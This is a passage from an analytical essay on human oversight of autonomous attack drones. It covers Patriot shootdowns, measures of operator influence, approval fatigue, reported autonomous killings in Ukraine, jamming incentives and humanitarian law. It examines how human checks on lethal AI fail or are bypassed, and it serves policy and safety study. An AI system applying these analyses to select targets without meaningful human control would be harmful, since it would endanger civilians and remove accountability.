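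Those numbers show why trust was so dangerous. With two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, the system and its crews handled friendly aircraft correctly about 99.995% of the time. But US batteries fired at only 11 objects, and two were friendly, so 18% of engagements were mistakes. A crew who had heard that the software was nearly always right could easily have believed that an object the system classified as a missile was nearly always a missile. The operator of a drone searching for a few fighters among thousands of civilians would be in the same position.

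The Defense Science Board's recommendation to give operators more control seems right, but the second shootdown shows that adding a human step is not enough. The tactical director, who was part of the safeguard, fired the missile unintentionally because the order did not make its effect clear.

### How much a person adds

A person can also understand every button and still have almost no influence on who is attacked. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. Suppose that someone knows what the machine recommended in each encounter and tries to guess whether an attack followed. If the operator always obeys, the guess is always right, and the operator has added nothing. If the operator ignores the machine, its recommendation is no help in guessing, and the outcome is entirely the operator's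 doing. The measure is

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where Z is whether an attack takes place, Y is the machine's recommendation, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The top line is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once the recommendation is known.

For example, if the machine recommends attacking in half of all encounters, an operator who follows it 90% of the time, whether or not it recommends attacking, has a share of 47%. An operator who follows it 99% of the time has a share of 8%. The share measures the operator's influence, not the quality of their judgement. In the laboratory experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, final identifications matched the robot's opinion about 79% of the time, which gives the participants a share of roughly 75%. The robot had the other quarter, although its opinions contained no information.

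Douer and Meyer then calculate the share a perfectly rational operator would have, which depends mainly on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other things (their sensitivity). If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the person's share falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. If their sensitivities are equal, the person's share is about 40% to 60% when both are very good and 60% to 80% when both are poor. So the better the drone gets at recognising targets, the less its operator contributes, even if the operator must still approve every attack.

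There is an exception when the operator weighs mistakes very differently from the designers. The operator will then rely less on the machine, and the share can rise to 40% or 50% even when the machine is three times as sensitive. An operator who thought a drone's reward function undervalued civilians would behave this way.

The model assumes that the person has information the machine lacks, knows how good the machine is, and has enough time. An operator who sees only the drone's video and label would probably add less. Because the model has no time limit, it can give the same share to operators who must approve attacks and operators who can only veto them. In combat, when an operator is too slow to respond, an attack that needs approval does not happen, but one that can only be vetoed goes ahead.

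An operator with a low share can also be valuable. One who overruled the machine once in 1,000 encounters, and saved a civilian each time, would have a share of about 1%, but most people would want to keep that operator. The measure is more useful for identifying human roles that exist only on paper than for showing that a role is worthless.

Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much people contributed to the outcome and with how much they thought they had contributed. The main exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on a system that was much better than they were. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, relied too much on a useless robot. Both groups misjudged the machine's ability relative to their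 own, which suggests that operators need accurate information about a machine's error rates more than general warnings to trust it less.

### The time budget

Suppose ten drones each send one operator an approval request every minute. The operator has six seconds per request. If a sound check takes 20 seconds, the ten requests require 200 seconds of work every minute, so the unit needs at least four operators.

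Four would still leave little slack, because requests arrive at uneven intervals. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that checks vary widely in length around 20 seconds.

| Operators | Share of time spent checking | Average wait before a check begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | More than 100% | Grows without limit |
| 4 | 83% | 20 seconds |
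| 5 | 67% | 4 seconds |
| 6 | 56% | 1 second |

A swarm of 100 drones would need at least 34 operators, which would cancel much of the saving in staff that makes swarms attractive. The 20-second figure is an assumption, but not a high one. Horowitz and Kahn allowed 7 to 10 seconds for comparing one aircraft with a short list of features, and checking a street for civilians should take longer.

A military that did not want to pay for extra operators could have each one approve requests faster. Ten drones make 600 requests an hour, and if 1% are mistaken, an operator should refuse six. In the used-car experiment described earlier, people overrode only about two-fifths of the wrong advice. At that rate, an operator would approve three or four mistaken attacks every hour. Operators might do much better than that, but they would have an average of only six seconds to judge each request.

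Long practice may not make people better supervisors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI software agents, in which users who must repeatedly click to let the agent continue stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also lose the skills needed to spot mistakes, because the agent does the work that kept those skills fresh. This is a position paper and is not about weapons, but Patriot officers lost skills in a similar way.

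If each of the ten drones requests a check only once every ten minutes, one operator spends 200 of every 600 seconds on checks and has time to look twice. A military can reduce the number of requests by using fewer drones or by making more of the decision before launch.

### Approval before launch

Before launch, a commander could approve a named type of target along with the area and time limits that a safety filter enforces. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests a model from medicine, the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would similarly use an "advance control directive" to set out what an autonomous weapon may do when events move too fast for them, or so slowly that nobody could stay alert.

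Devitt wants the people who approve a directive to have worked with the system during development, exercises and simulation, not just to sign a form. Engineers would slow down simulations of fast weapons so that commanders could examine each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones so that commanders did not lose interest. For swarms, commanders would study the results of many simulated runs to learn how the drones behave together. After an incident, investigators could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed.

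Having commanders decide in advance is the best way to deal with the lack of time, because they can think carefully beforehand. The cadets' attention to test records modestly suggests that officers would use the information well. But the comparison with medical directives is limited, because patients decide about their own bodies, while commanders would decide about other people's. A doctor can also interpret a directive when the patient's situation doesn't quite match it, whereas a drone's policy will act even if the battlefield is not what the commander foresaw.

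Patriot shows how approval in advance can go wrong. Its operating rules were in effect such an approval, meant for a war with heavy missile attacks, but the Army used them in skies full of friendly aircraft. A directive therefore becomes less reliable as the conditions the drone meets differ from those it describes, which is a reason to keep the area small and the period short. Devitt leaves open which limits a directive should contain and whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for one to work.

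Even a good directive leaves the policy holding the decision to kill if it can pick the individual target and attack without asking again.

### Stopping an attack

Patriot's operators could abort a missile in flight, but the system still shot down the F-18. A stop button is a weak safeguard on its own because it helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and they may have only seconds. It is more useful when a mistake unfolds slowly, as when a drone circles a wedding for several minutes before attacking.

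What the drone does when its operator doesn't respond matters more than whether the operator has a button to press. The experiments strengthen the case for requiring the operator's approval before the drone attacks, because they suggest that people often fail to object even when asked for their opinion.

The same choice arises when the radio link fails. A drone could hold its fire and return, continue to attack under its advance approval, or follow different rules in different places. Holding fire gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, because jamming would disarm the drone. But if the drone continues, the enemy can remove the operator's veto at will by jamming. Some drones already fly without any link. A commander could reasonably let a drone continue over an empty stretch of sea, but should have it hold its fire over a village, where facts checked before launch go out of date sooner.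 The directive should specify which rule applies, and the crew should rehearse it, or somebody may repeat the tactical director's mistake and give an order without knowing what it will do.

### Time and information to refuse

Operators need enough time to check each request properly. A military can measure how long that takes by testing operators on realistic scenes that include some wrong requests. If the time runs out, the request should lapse.

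Supervisors also need information they can check the machine's judgment against. Most participants in Holbrook's experiments, who could not look at the symbol again, deferred to the machine, whereas most of the West Point cadets, who could compare the aircraft with a guide, did not. The tasks differed in too many other ways to prove that the chance to check made the difference, but Douer and Meyer's model also implies that a person contributes most when they have information the machine lacks. A second camera or a report from troops nearby would therefore help more than a larger picture of what the drone has already seen.

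Many designers also want operators to record their own judgement before they see the drone's output. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people agree with an AI more readily when they see its answer first. This precaution is sensible but not sufficient, because Holbrook's participants all committed to an answer before they heard the robot's.

Finally, operators have to be able to refuse without being penalised. Kahn and colleagues warn that if a military's procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes are the organisation's, not the operator's. In Hawley's view, the Patriot crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Operators will learn to approve if they expect a reprimand for every missed target but none for a wrongful approval that nobody will discover.

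### Records for an inquiry

The Defense Science Board complained that it often had too little data to establish exactly what had failed in the Patriot incidents. A drone can record far more than a 2003 missile battery could, but a log of its sensors and commands would not be enough. Investigators also need to know what the operator's screen showed and for how long, what other requests were waiting, and which version of the policy was running. Without these records, an inquiry can easily blame the last person to touch the controls.

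Such records would be useful even when nothing has gone wrong. An operator who approves 999 of 1,000 requests may have an excellent drone or may have stopped checking the requests. Supervisors could test this by inserting a few false requests during training and counting how many the operator refuses. They could also use Douer and Meyer's formula to calculate how much the operator contributes to the outcomes and, if that share fell towards zero, investigate.

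### Authority to ground the system

Somebody must be able to take every copy of a policy out of service, because all the drones running it share its defects. In 1992, Hawley warned the Army's system and training developers about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and by his account he "got nowhere". He understood the danger but had no power to change the mode. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had that power but chose a workaround that kept the system running.

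Their choice is understandable. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and almost certainly destroyed every one, and the missiles killed nobody. Suspending its use might have led to more deaths than it prevented. A commander who depends on a weapon will often face this kind of pressure, which is a reason to give someone else the authority to suspend its use as well, and to agree in advance on the conditions for doing so.

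If tests correctly put a drone's rate of wrongful attacks at 1%, the chance of two or more wrongful attacks in the first 20 is under 2%. A rule that grounded the fleet after two would therefore seldom do so by chance, though it would depend on investigators finding out whom the drones had killed. The person in charge could also withdraw only the permission to attack and keep the drones flying as scouts. That order would be easier to give because the troops would still have the drones' help.

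## What is known of autonomous drones that have killed

An operator can refuse or stop an attack only while connected to the drone. In two attacks in Ukraine, drones reportedly killed people without a connection to an operator. One was a Ukrainian test on Russian soldiers in 2024, and the other was a Russian strike on a petrol station in July 2026. The table also lists two claims, about Libya and Crimea, but nobody has established that anyone died in either case.

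| Case | What people chose | What the software reportedly chose | Reported deaths | Origin of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libya, reported in 2021 | Not stated | Targets, without a data link | None established | United Nations experts |
| Near Bakhmut, 2024 | An area | What to attack inside it | About two soldiers | A Ukrainian drone maker |
| Crimea, 2026 | Not stated | Targets | None reported | Ukraine's former defence minister |
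| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A petrol station | An object there, probably a propane tank | Three civilians | Ukrainian investigators |

### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist first reported the drones' use on 10 June 2026, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy (Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*). By his account, Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front line two years earlier in "Terminator mode". During the test, near the heavily contested town of Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, the drones cut their communications link and searched for targets with onboard AI (Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026)).

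Before the search began, people chose the area and the number of drones, and switched on a mode that did not allow later approval. The software then determined what to attack. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is literally true, the software did not try to distinguish soldiers from civilians, or active fighters from those who were wounded or surrendering. Whether the attack was lawful would then have depended on what the commanders knew about who was in the area, which is not clear from the coverage.

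The drones sent back no video, so operators flew piloted drones to the area afterwards. Kokhanovskyy said they found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. UNITED24 Media describes his statements as the only evidence, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (ntv, 2026) treats the story as a weapons producer's claim. That is more accurate than Wilkins's headline, *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, because one person's account, with no published recording, does not confirm the killings.

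The story is still plausible, because a drone that attacks everything it detects does not need to distinguish targets. This simpler task may have been possible in 2024, even though the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded in June 2025, a year after the test, that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently.

It is harder to establish that the drones caused the deaths. Other weapons were in use around Chasiv Yar, and a piloted drone that arrives later may show bodies without showing what killed them. Even if the account is right in every detail, it is almost no evidence of how reliable the drones are. If the two soldiers and the truck were hit in three separate attacks, all on lawful targets, those three successes would still be compatible with a wrongful-attack rate as high as 63%, by the formula applied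 earlier to the 27 intercepts. The inspection could also have missed victims elsewhere in the area.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a small fixed-wing Russian drone, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an account on 24 August, citing Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators.

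These investigators say that people programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that software selected the final target as the drone approached. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that developers had trained the system to recognise propane tanks.

The physical evidence is much better than for Bakhmut. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes it in detail. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio, but it does not show that software chose the target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates would not need an antenna either.

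Investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, who called the computer "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting. It is weak proof on its own, because Nvidia told Gizmodo that it sells the computer to students, developers and startups (Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*), and it could be on board just to help the drone navigate.

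The computer's contents are more informative. Its makers had not encrypted it, so investigators could view stored images of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of target it was meant to recognise and attack. A drone heading for a fixed point would have little use for that code, and one whose pilot picks the target might have it but would also need an antenna. The code and the missing antenna together support the investigators' conclusion much better than either does alone.

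Most of this evidence still comes from one side in a war, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed the module in each, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. But Meduza points out that the article does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Accounts also differ on where the modules came from. Meduza attributes the unencrypted one to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider refers to computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. It is a reasonable but unconfirmed inference that the drones in one attack worked in the same way.

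The drone hit the wall before reaching the tanks, so it is also unclear from the crash site which object the software had selected, if any. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* rightly describes the target as only "likely" propane tanks.

According to the current account, the immediate cause of the three deaths was that the drone failed to fly around a building, not that its software mistook people for a fuel tank. They would probably have died even if a person had marked the exact tank before launch, had the drone flown the same way. A pilot with live video might have steered past the wall, or seen people sheltering nearby and turned away. The lack of an operator may therefore have mattered as much for the flying as for the choice of target.

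The people who planned the strike put civilians in danger when they decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. A direct hit on a propane tank could also have killed people nearby.

### Unsettled claims about Libya and Crimea

News outlets had already reported a first killing by an autonomous drone. In March 2021, the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) notes that the panel's report does not make clear whether these drones killed anyone. The panel's wording also describes what the drones were programmed to be able to do, so they may still have had a data link at the time.

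Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine is conducting its own tests in Russian-annexed Crimea with AI systems that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from these attacks. Yildirim says there were no civilian casualties, which does not rule out deaths among soldiers. Neither statement is strong evidence of safety, because people who launch a drone without a video link may not learn whom it hit.

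The tests may also conflict with Ukraine's stated policy. UNITED24 Media reports that Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the final stage. The rules may exempt experiments, but if they do not, the tests violate them. In NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, Fedorov describes systems that attack targets autonomously as the next stage of military development.

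### Trained recognition, not a reinforcement-learning policy

The Zaporizhzhia drones seem to have used image recognition. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes the recovered software as object-recognition code, and dev.ua mentions target templates. Coverage of the Bakhmut test does not explain how the software was trained, but searching an area for people and vehicles also sounds like image recognition.

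None of these accounts mentions RL, so neither Bakhmut nor Zaporizhzhia can serve as an example of a killing by an RL policy, and no public report appears to attribute one to such a policy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which Russian freelancers developed attack-drone software that used an image classifier and a small language model, but RL does not appear in that case either. An RL policy may still have killed someone without this being reported, since militaries seldom disclose their training methods.

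Some commentary blurs this distinction. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes both attacks and then argues that AI-enabled weapons can exploit opportunities that their designers did not foresee. As evidence of this "emergent" behaviour, it links to the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which RL agents learned to ride boxes. That experiment is good evidence about RL, but it is weak evidence about a drone that looks for propane tanks because a person put them on its target list.

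The difference also affects what an inquiry can find out. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could open the drone's computer and read what it was meant to attack, though not why its network might classify a particular shape as a tank. If an RL policy had chosen the target, they might have found only a network that turned camera images into commands. The reward function, which would show what the designers valued, is needed only in training, so it would probably have stayed on a computer in Russia. Investigators could still have tested the recovered network, but they would have had to guess which scenes to try.

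RL might even have prevented the crash, because a policy trained to fly among buildings could have cleared the one near the station. The drone would then have reached the propane tanks, and no one can say whether more or fewer people would have died. Training a drone to fly better makes it more likely to arrive where its software directs it, which helps civilians only if the software directs it to the right place.

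The two attacks are still relevant to RL because they suggest that armed forces will let software choose targets before it is sophisticated or well tested. A developer could use an RL policy to choose the targets instead, and the drone would look the same from the outside.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, using the video it sends back. An enemy can jam these signals, cutting off the video to the pilot or the commands to the drone. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine developed drones with machine vision in response to Russian jamming and electronic reconnaissance, because too many drones were losing their signal before they reached the target.

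In this first response, the pilot still selects the target, and software then guides the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails. Russia introduced this approach with the Lancet-3 munition in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a jam-resistant light attack drone whose operators still choose the target (Institute for the Study of War). Meduza reports that both sides have so far used machine vision at scale only in this form.

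Having a pilot select the target works only if the link lasts until the pilot can see it. Suppose jamming starts two kilometres from the target and the camera can show a lorry clearly only from 500 metres. The pilot then loses the picture a kilometre and a half too early. The military can send the drone home, accept that it will probably miss, or let software find the lorry. As jammers reach further, the software has to take over sooner, eventually before anyone has seen the target.

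Removing the radio altogether has further advantages, because the enemy then has no link to jam or take over and no transmission to detect. Better jamming by one side therefore gives the other a reason to build drones that don't need a link, much as Sparrow predicted in 2007. Another reason is to save staff. Ukraine reportedly used one pilot for each of the roughly 100 drones it sent against Russian airbases in June 2025 (Lieber Institute, *Whose Decision Was It?*, 2026). McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will lead drones to replace human targeting completely.

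Ukraine has not yet used fully autonomous drones to kill. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold within a year, but that a human still decides on each strike. The ministry has an interest in saying that humans make these decisions, though CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also describes full autonomy as an aspiration and human oversight of attacks as critical. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian developers are cautious about relying entirely on AI.

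Jamming is also a stronger reason to let software choose the target in some attacks than in others. It can explain why the Zaporizhzhia drone had to steer itself, but not why software had to choose the target, since a petrol station stays in one place. If Russian planners wanted to hit a propane tank, they could have marked it on a photograph before launch and had the software find only that tank. Near Bakhmut, the targets were soldiers and vehicles that could move after launch, so nobody could have marked them reliably in advance. The military argument for letting software choose is therefore strongest when the targets are people who may move, and they are also among the hardest targets for software to judge.

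### Control without a link

Once a drone has no link, most of the safeguards for operators are useless, and the people who launched it can control only what they set beforehand.

The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) accepts this and declares the requirement for human approval of every lethal attack "effectively dead". That goes too far, since a human reportedly still approves many Ukrainian strikes. More usefully, it proposes that commanders exercise their responsibility by choosing a program for the drone and marking on a map where it may operate, much as they would under Devitt's advance directives.

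Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia show that much would depend on which program and area people select. Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that the Ukrainian unit did select a program and an area, but the program was to attack everything. That could be defensible in a trench line that scouts had just watched for hours, but not in a village. In Zaporizhzhia, a map that permitted attacks on the petrol station would have permitted this one. A commander willing to give up that target could have prevented the attack by excluding inhabited parts of the city from the map.

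The crash also shows that limiting only where a drone may attack leaves civilians along its route unprotected. This drone hit the building on its way to the station, and a drone that fails in flight can explode anywhere along its route. Planners would also have to check the route for civilians, or keep the warhead from arming until the drone was close to its target. Late arming would not have helped these three people, because they were too near the target.

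Without a link to the drone, the attacker also learns less about the strike. Ukraine had to send piloted drones to learn what its test had hit. Small Wars Journal warns that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes an attack harder to review and easier to deny. An onboard recorder would help only if it survived, and a drone that works as intended destroys itself. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because some of the drones failed to explode and the computer was unencrypted. The Russian unit that launched the drones may know less about what its software did than the Ukrainians who recovered them, in which case it could not tell whether the software needed correcting.

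## What the law requires, and what states and the public accept

The law of war has no rules specific to autonomous weapons, apart from the treaties on mines. A drone whose learned policy decides to attack therefore falls under the same general rules as a rifle or an artillery shell. Those rules assume that a person judges each attack, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone can judge an attack by a weapon whose choices nobody can predict.

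The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and works with victims of war, applies the rules to autonomous weapons in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The paper is also part of a campaign for a new treaty, so some of its conclusions go further than the existing rules clearly do.

### Judging every attack before launch

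The rules apply to each "attack", and it is not obvious when a drone's attack begins. The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack. It holds that each begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can make a legal judgement after that. Some lawyers disagree, but a 1996 treaty on mines supports the ICRC's view, since it applies several of the usual rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine.

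Before launch, commanders must therefore assess every strike the drone might make anywhere in its area while it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. Suppose tests correctly show that 1% of a drone's attacks are wrongful, and a commander expects it to attack 50 times. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The law requires the commander to have good grounds for expecting lawful strikes, based on the information reasonably available, but it does not require certainty. If it did, the commander could not launch the drone, and most artillery fire would be unlawful too. Limiting the drone to two attacks would reduce the chance of a wrongful attack to 2%, which makes good grounds easier to find.

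Distinction is easiest to respect when a target's legal status cannot change between launch and strike. A warship or a military radar is a military objective "by nature", but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it serves a military use, such as carrying troops. People's status can change even faster, because a fighter who is wounded or surrenders is protected at once. The ICRC observes that militaries have typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. It thinks that using them against people is difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with distinction. This objection also applies to a drone with perfectly readable rules, which could still fail to detect that a soldier was surrendering.

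Proportionality requires the commander to compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. Both depend on where and when the drone strikes, which the commander does not know. Destroying a fuel lorry may bring a large military advantage the day before an offensive and little a week later, and the harm will be greater beside a market than on an empty road. The commander would have to be satisfied that even the worst foreseeable strike was proportionate. An RL policy makes this harder because it learned its trade-offs in training, perhaps months earlier. Unless its inputs reflected the change in the war, it would give the lorry the same weight on both days.

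States also disagree about how many strikes a commander may count together. The ICRC accepts that a military sending several weapons against the radars of one air-defence system may consider what each strike contributes to defeating the whole system. But a commander must justify unrelated strikes separately, even if they happen during the same flight. For example, a commander who sent a swarm to hunt lorries could not justify a disproportionate strike on one by citing the value of hitting nineteen others.

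The duty to take precautions is probably the hardest rule to meet with a drone that has no radio link. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The ICRC argues that instructions given in advance are not enough on their own, which counts against relying only on Devitt's advance control directives. It also argues that commanders cannot excuse a missing precaution on the grounds that their chosen weapon made it impossible. If commanders could use a drone that lets a person intervene, and doing so would reduce harm to civilians, the law may require them to use it.

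This legal duty is close to Simpson and Müller's moral condition that the danger to civilians be as low as the technology allows, but it is somewhat looser, because what is "feasible" depends on military considerations as well as humanitarian ones. A commander facing heavy jamming could argue that no supervised drone would have reached the target. That would reasonably defend an attack on a warship at sea, but it would not make an attack on a crowded street proportionate.

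### Whether opacity makes a weapon unlawful

The law also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. A careful commander cannot cure this defect, because the prohibition concerns the weapon in its normal or expected use. The ICRC argues that opacity can bring an autonomous weapon under it. The argument is roughly this:

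1. To direct a weapon at a military objective, its user must know what it will attack.
2. Users who cannot understand, predict or explain the weapon's output do not know this.
3. Using the weapon is therefore "tantamount to blind firing".
4. The weapon is therefore indiscriminate by nature.

The second step is doubtful because it conflates understanding, prediction and explanation. A gunner can predict roughly where a shell will land without being able to explain the propellant's chemistry. Similarly, a commander might have good evidence that an opaque policy, released over a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships, will attack only enemy warships. To direct a weapon and limit its effects, the commander mainly has to predict what it will do.

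Explanations still matter because users can check predictions against them. Users who cannot interpret a policy have no warning that it has learned, say, to attack anything with a trailer. Opacity is therefore a stronger legal reason not to use such a drone in a farming district than over the sea. Whether the drone is indiscriminate "by nature" would then depend on what the military acquired it to do.

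The ICRC says that users of complex swarms would have to base their predictions on probability distributions, and it finds it difficult to accept that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the effects. This objection is too broad, since armies already use probabilities to plan artillery fire. But an enemy can do little to change a shell's scatter, which depends mostly on physics, while a policy's errors depend on the behavior of people on the ground, some of whom will be trying to cause errors. The ICRC's conclusion is therefore more convincing for towns and for adaptive enemies than its argument about statistics suggests.

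In a June advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) singles out "non-deterministic AI" as a source of greater unpredictability. But determinism is a poor test of predictability. A frozen network can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and still surprise its users, because a drone's camera will almost never record exactly the same scene twice.

### What a weapons review could certify

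Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States carry out these reviews themselves and do not have to publish the results, so a review does little to reassure outsiders who distrust the military's own tests.

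A reviewer could certify a particular version of an opaque policy as lawful for a described use, but could not sensibly certify it as lawful everywhere. The described use might be attacking warships within a marked area for half an hour, with specified sensors and no civilian shipping present. The ICRC would demand more than a good test record, because it says the reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain the weapon. But it agrees that the review should address the weapon's normal or expected use, so a narrow use at least reduces the reviewer's work.

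Retraining can outpace legal review. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a change, including one made by machine learning, alters how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Engineers sent corrected agents to the X-62A within hours. A review that included live trials could not keep up with that pace, and a review that took only hours would probably be a formality.

A military might therefore ask its lawyers to approve the retraining process, with a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. Suppose these tests replay 2,000 recorded encounters, and the new version makes the same decision as the old one in all of them. By the 3/n rule used earlier for clean test records, it could still decide differently in up to 0.15% of similar encounters, or 15 in 10,000. The tests would provide no evidence about encounters unlike the recorded ones. Approving the process would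 help catch obvious damage from an update, but the approval would apply more to the tests than to the weapon itself.

Engineers could also separate the policy that flies the drone from a readable firing rule and retrain only the policy. Retraining could still change whom the drone attacks, because steering helps determine which target comes into range. Yet the new version would seem not to need another review, because the firing rule would be unchanged.

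A review of a frequently retrained policy could certify the limits around it, such as an area, a deadline and a maximum number of attacks. Existing treaties offer some precedent. A 1907 convention on sea mines included rules requiring mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions allows certain weapons that release fewer than ten smaller munitions, if each is designed to detect and attack a single target and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The states that joined it thus accepted some weapons that find their own targets, partly because of limits that an inspector can count or test. But these weapons are far simpler than an RL policy, and such limits would not make the policy's choice of target lawful.

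### Who answers for an attack nobody foresaw

The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that existing law can deal with autonomous weapons. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's summary, the people who deploy a weapon remain responsible for the results, including any precautionary assessments the weapon makes. The argument is attractive because it means officers cannot avoid their legal duties by delegating them to a machine.

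Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that such responsibility may not lead to a conviction. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution. He writes that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia strike "selected a target category, not a victim".

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Schmitt's position is about who has the legal duties, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz's is mainly about whom a court could punish. A state can break the rules on precaution even if no individual meant to kill a civilian, and an army can discipline an officer for carelessness. Commanders who say they could not have foreseen what an opaque policy would do have a good defense against the more serious charge of deliberately attacking civilians. But they also come close to admitting that they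 launched a weapon without adequate grounds for expecting its attacks to be lawful, which often strengthens the less serious charge of carelessness.

A commander who knows that a drone attacks wrongly 1% of the time and orders 500 attacks with it can be more than 99% sure that at least one will be wrongful. The commander foresees that somebody will probably die wrongfully, but does not foresee or want any particular death. A court could convict the commander more easily if it accepted recklessness than if it required intent about the specific attack. Even then, it would have to consider whether the commander could have used a more accurate weapon and whether the attacks justified the risk.

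Castellanos-Jankiewicz also points out that the experts' 2026 report in Geneva assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. He wants those companies to be liable, and states that field unpredictable weapons to have enforceable obligations. Company liability would be particularly useful for RL, because the people who design the reward function help set the threshold for attacking. A court that could not interpret the policy could still read the reward function and ask why it penalized killing a civilian so lightly. This would not settle every case, because a policy can learn the wrong goal from a well-chosen reward.

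### How four texts treat an opaque policy

The main texts on autonomous weapons all require some form of human control, but each would treat an opaque RL policy quite differently. The table compares a policy with frozen weights to one that keeps learning in use.

| Text | Main test | Frozen, opaque policy | Policy that keeps learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICRC recommendation, 2021, restated in 2026 | People can sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects | Probably prohibited in most uses | Prohibited |
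| Geneva experts' draft, July 2026 | People can anticipate and limit its effects; it is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Possible with testing, if a loose standard of explanation is enough | Probably prohibited |
| China's working paper, 2022 | It does not combine five unacceptable features | Allowed | Allowed if people can stop it |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Appropriate human judgement, realistic testing and senior approval | Allowed with testing | Needs new testing after changes |

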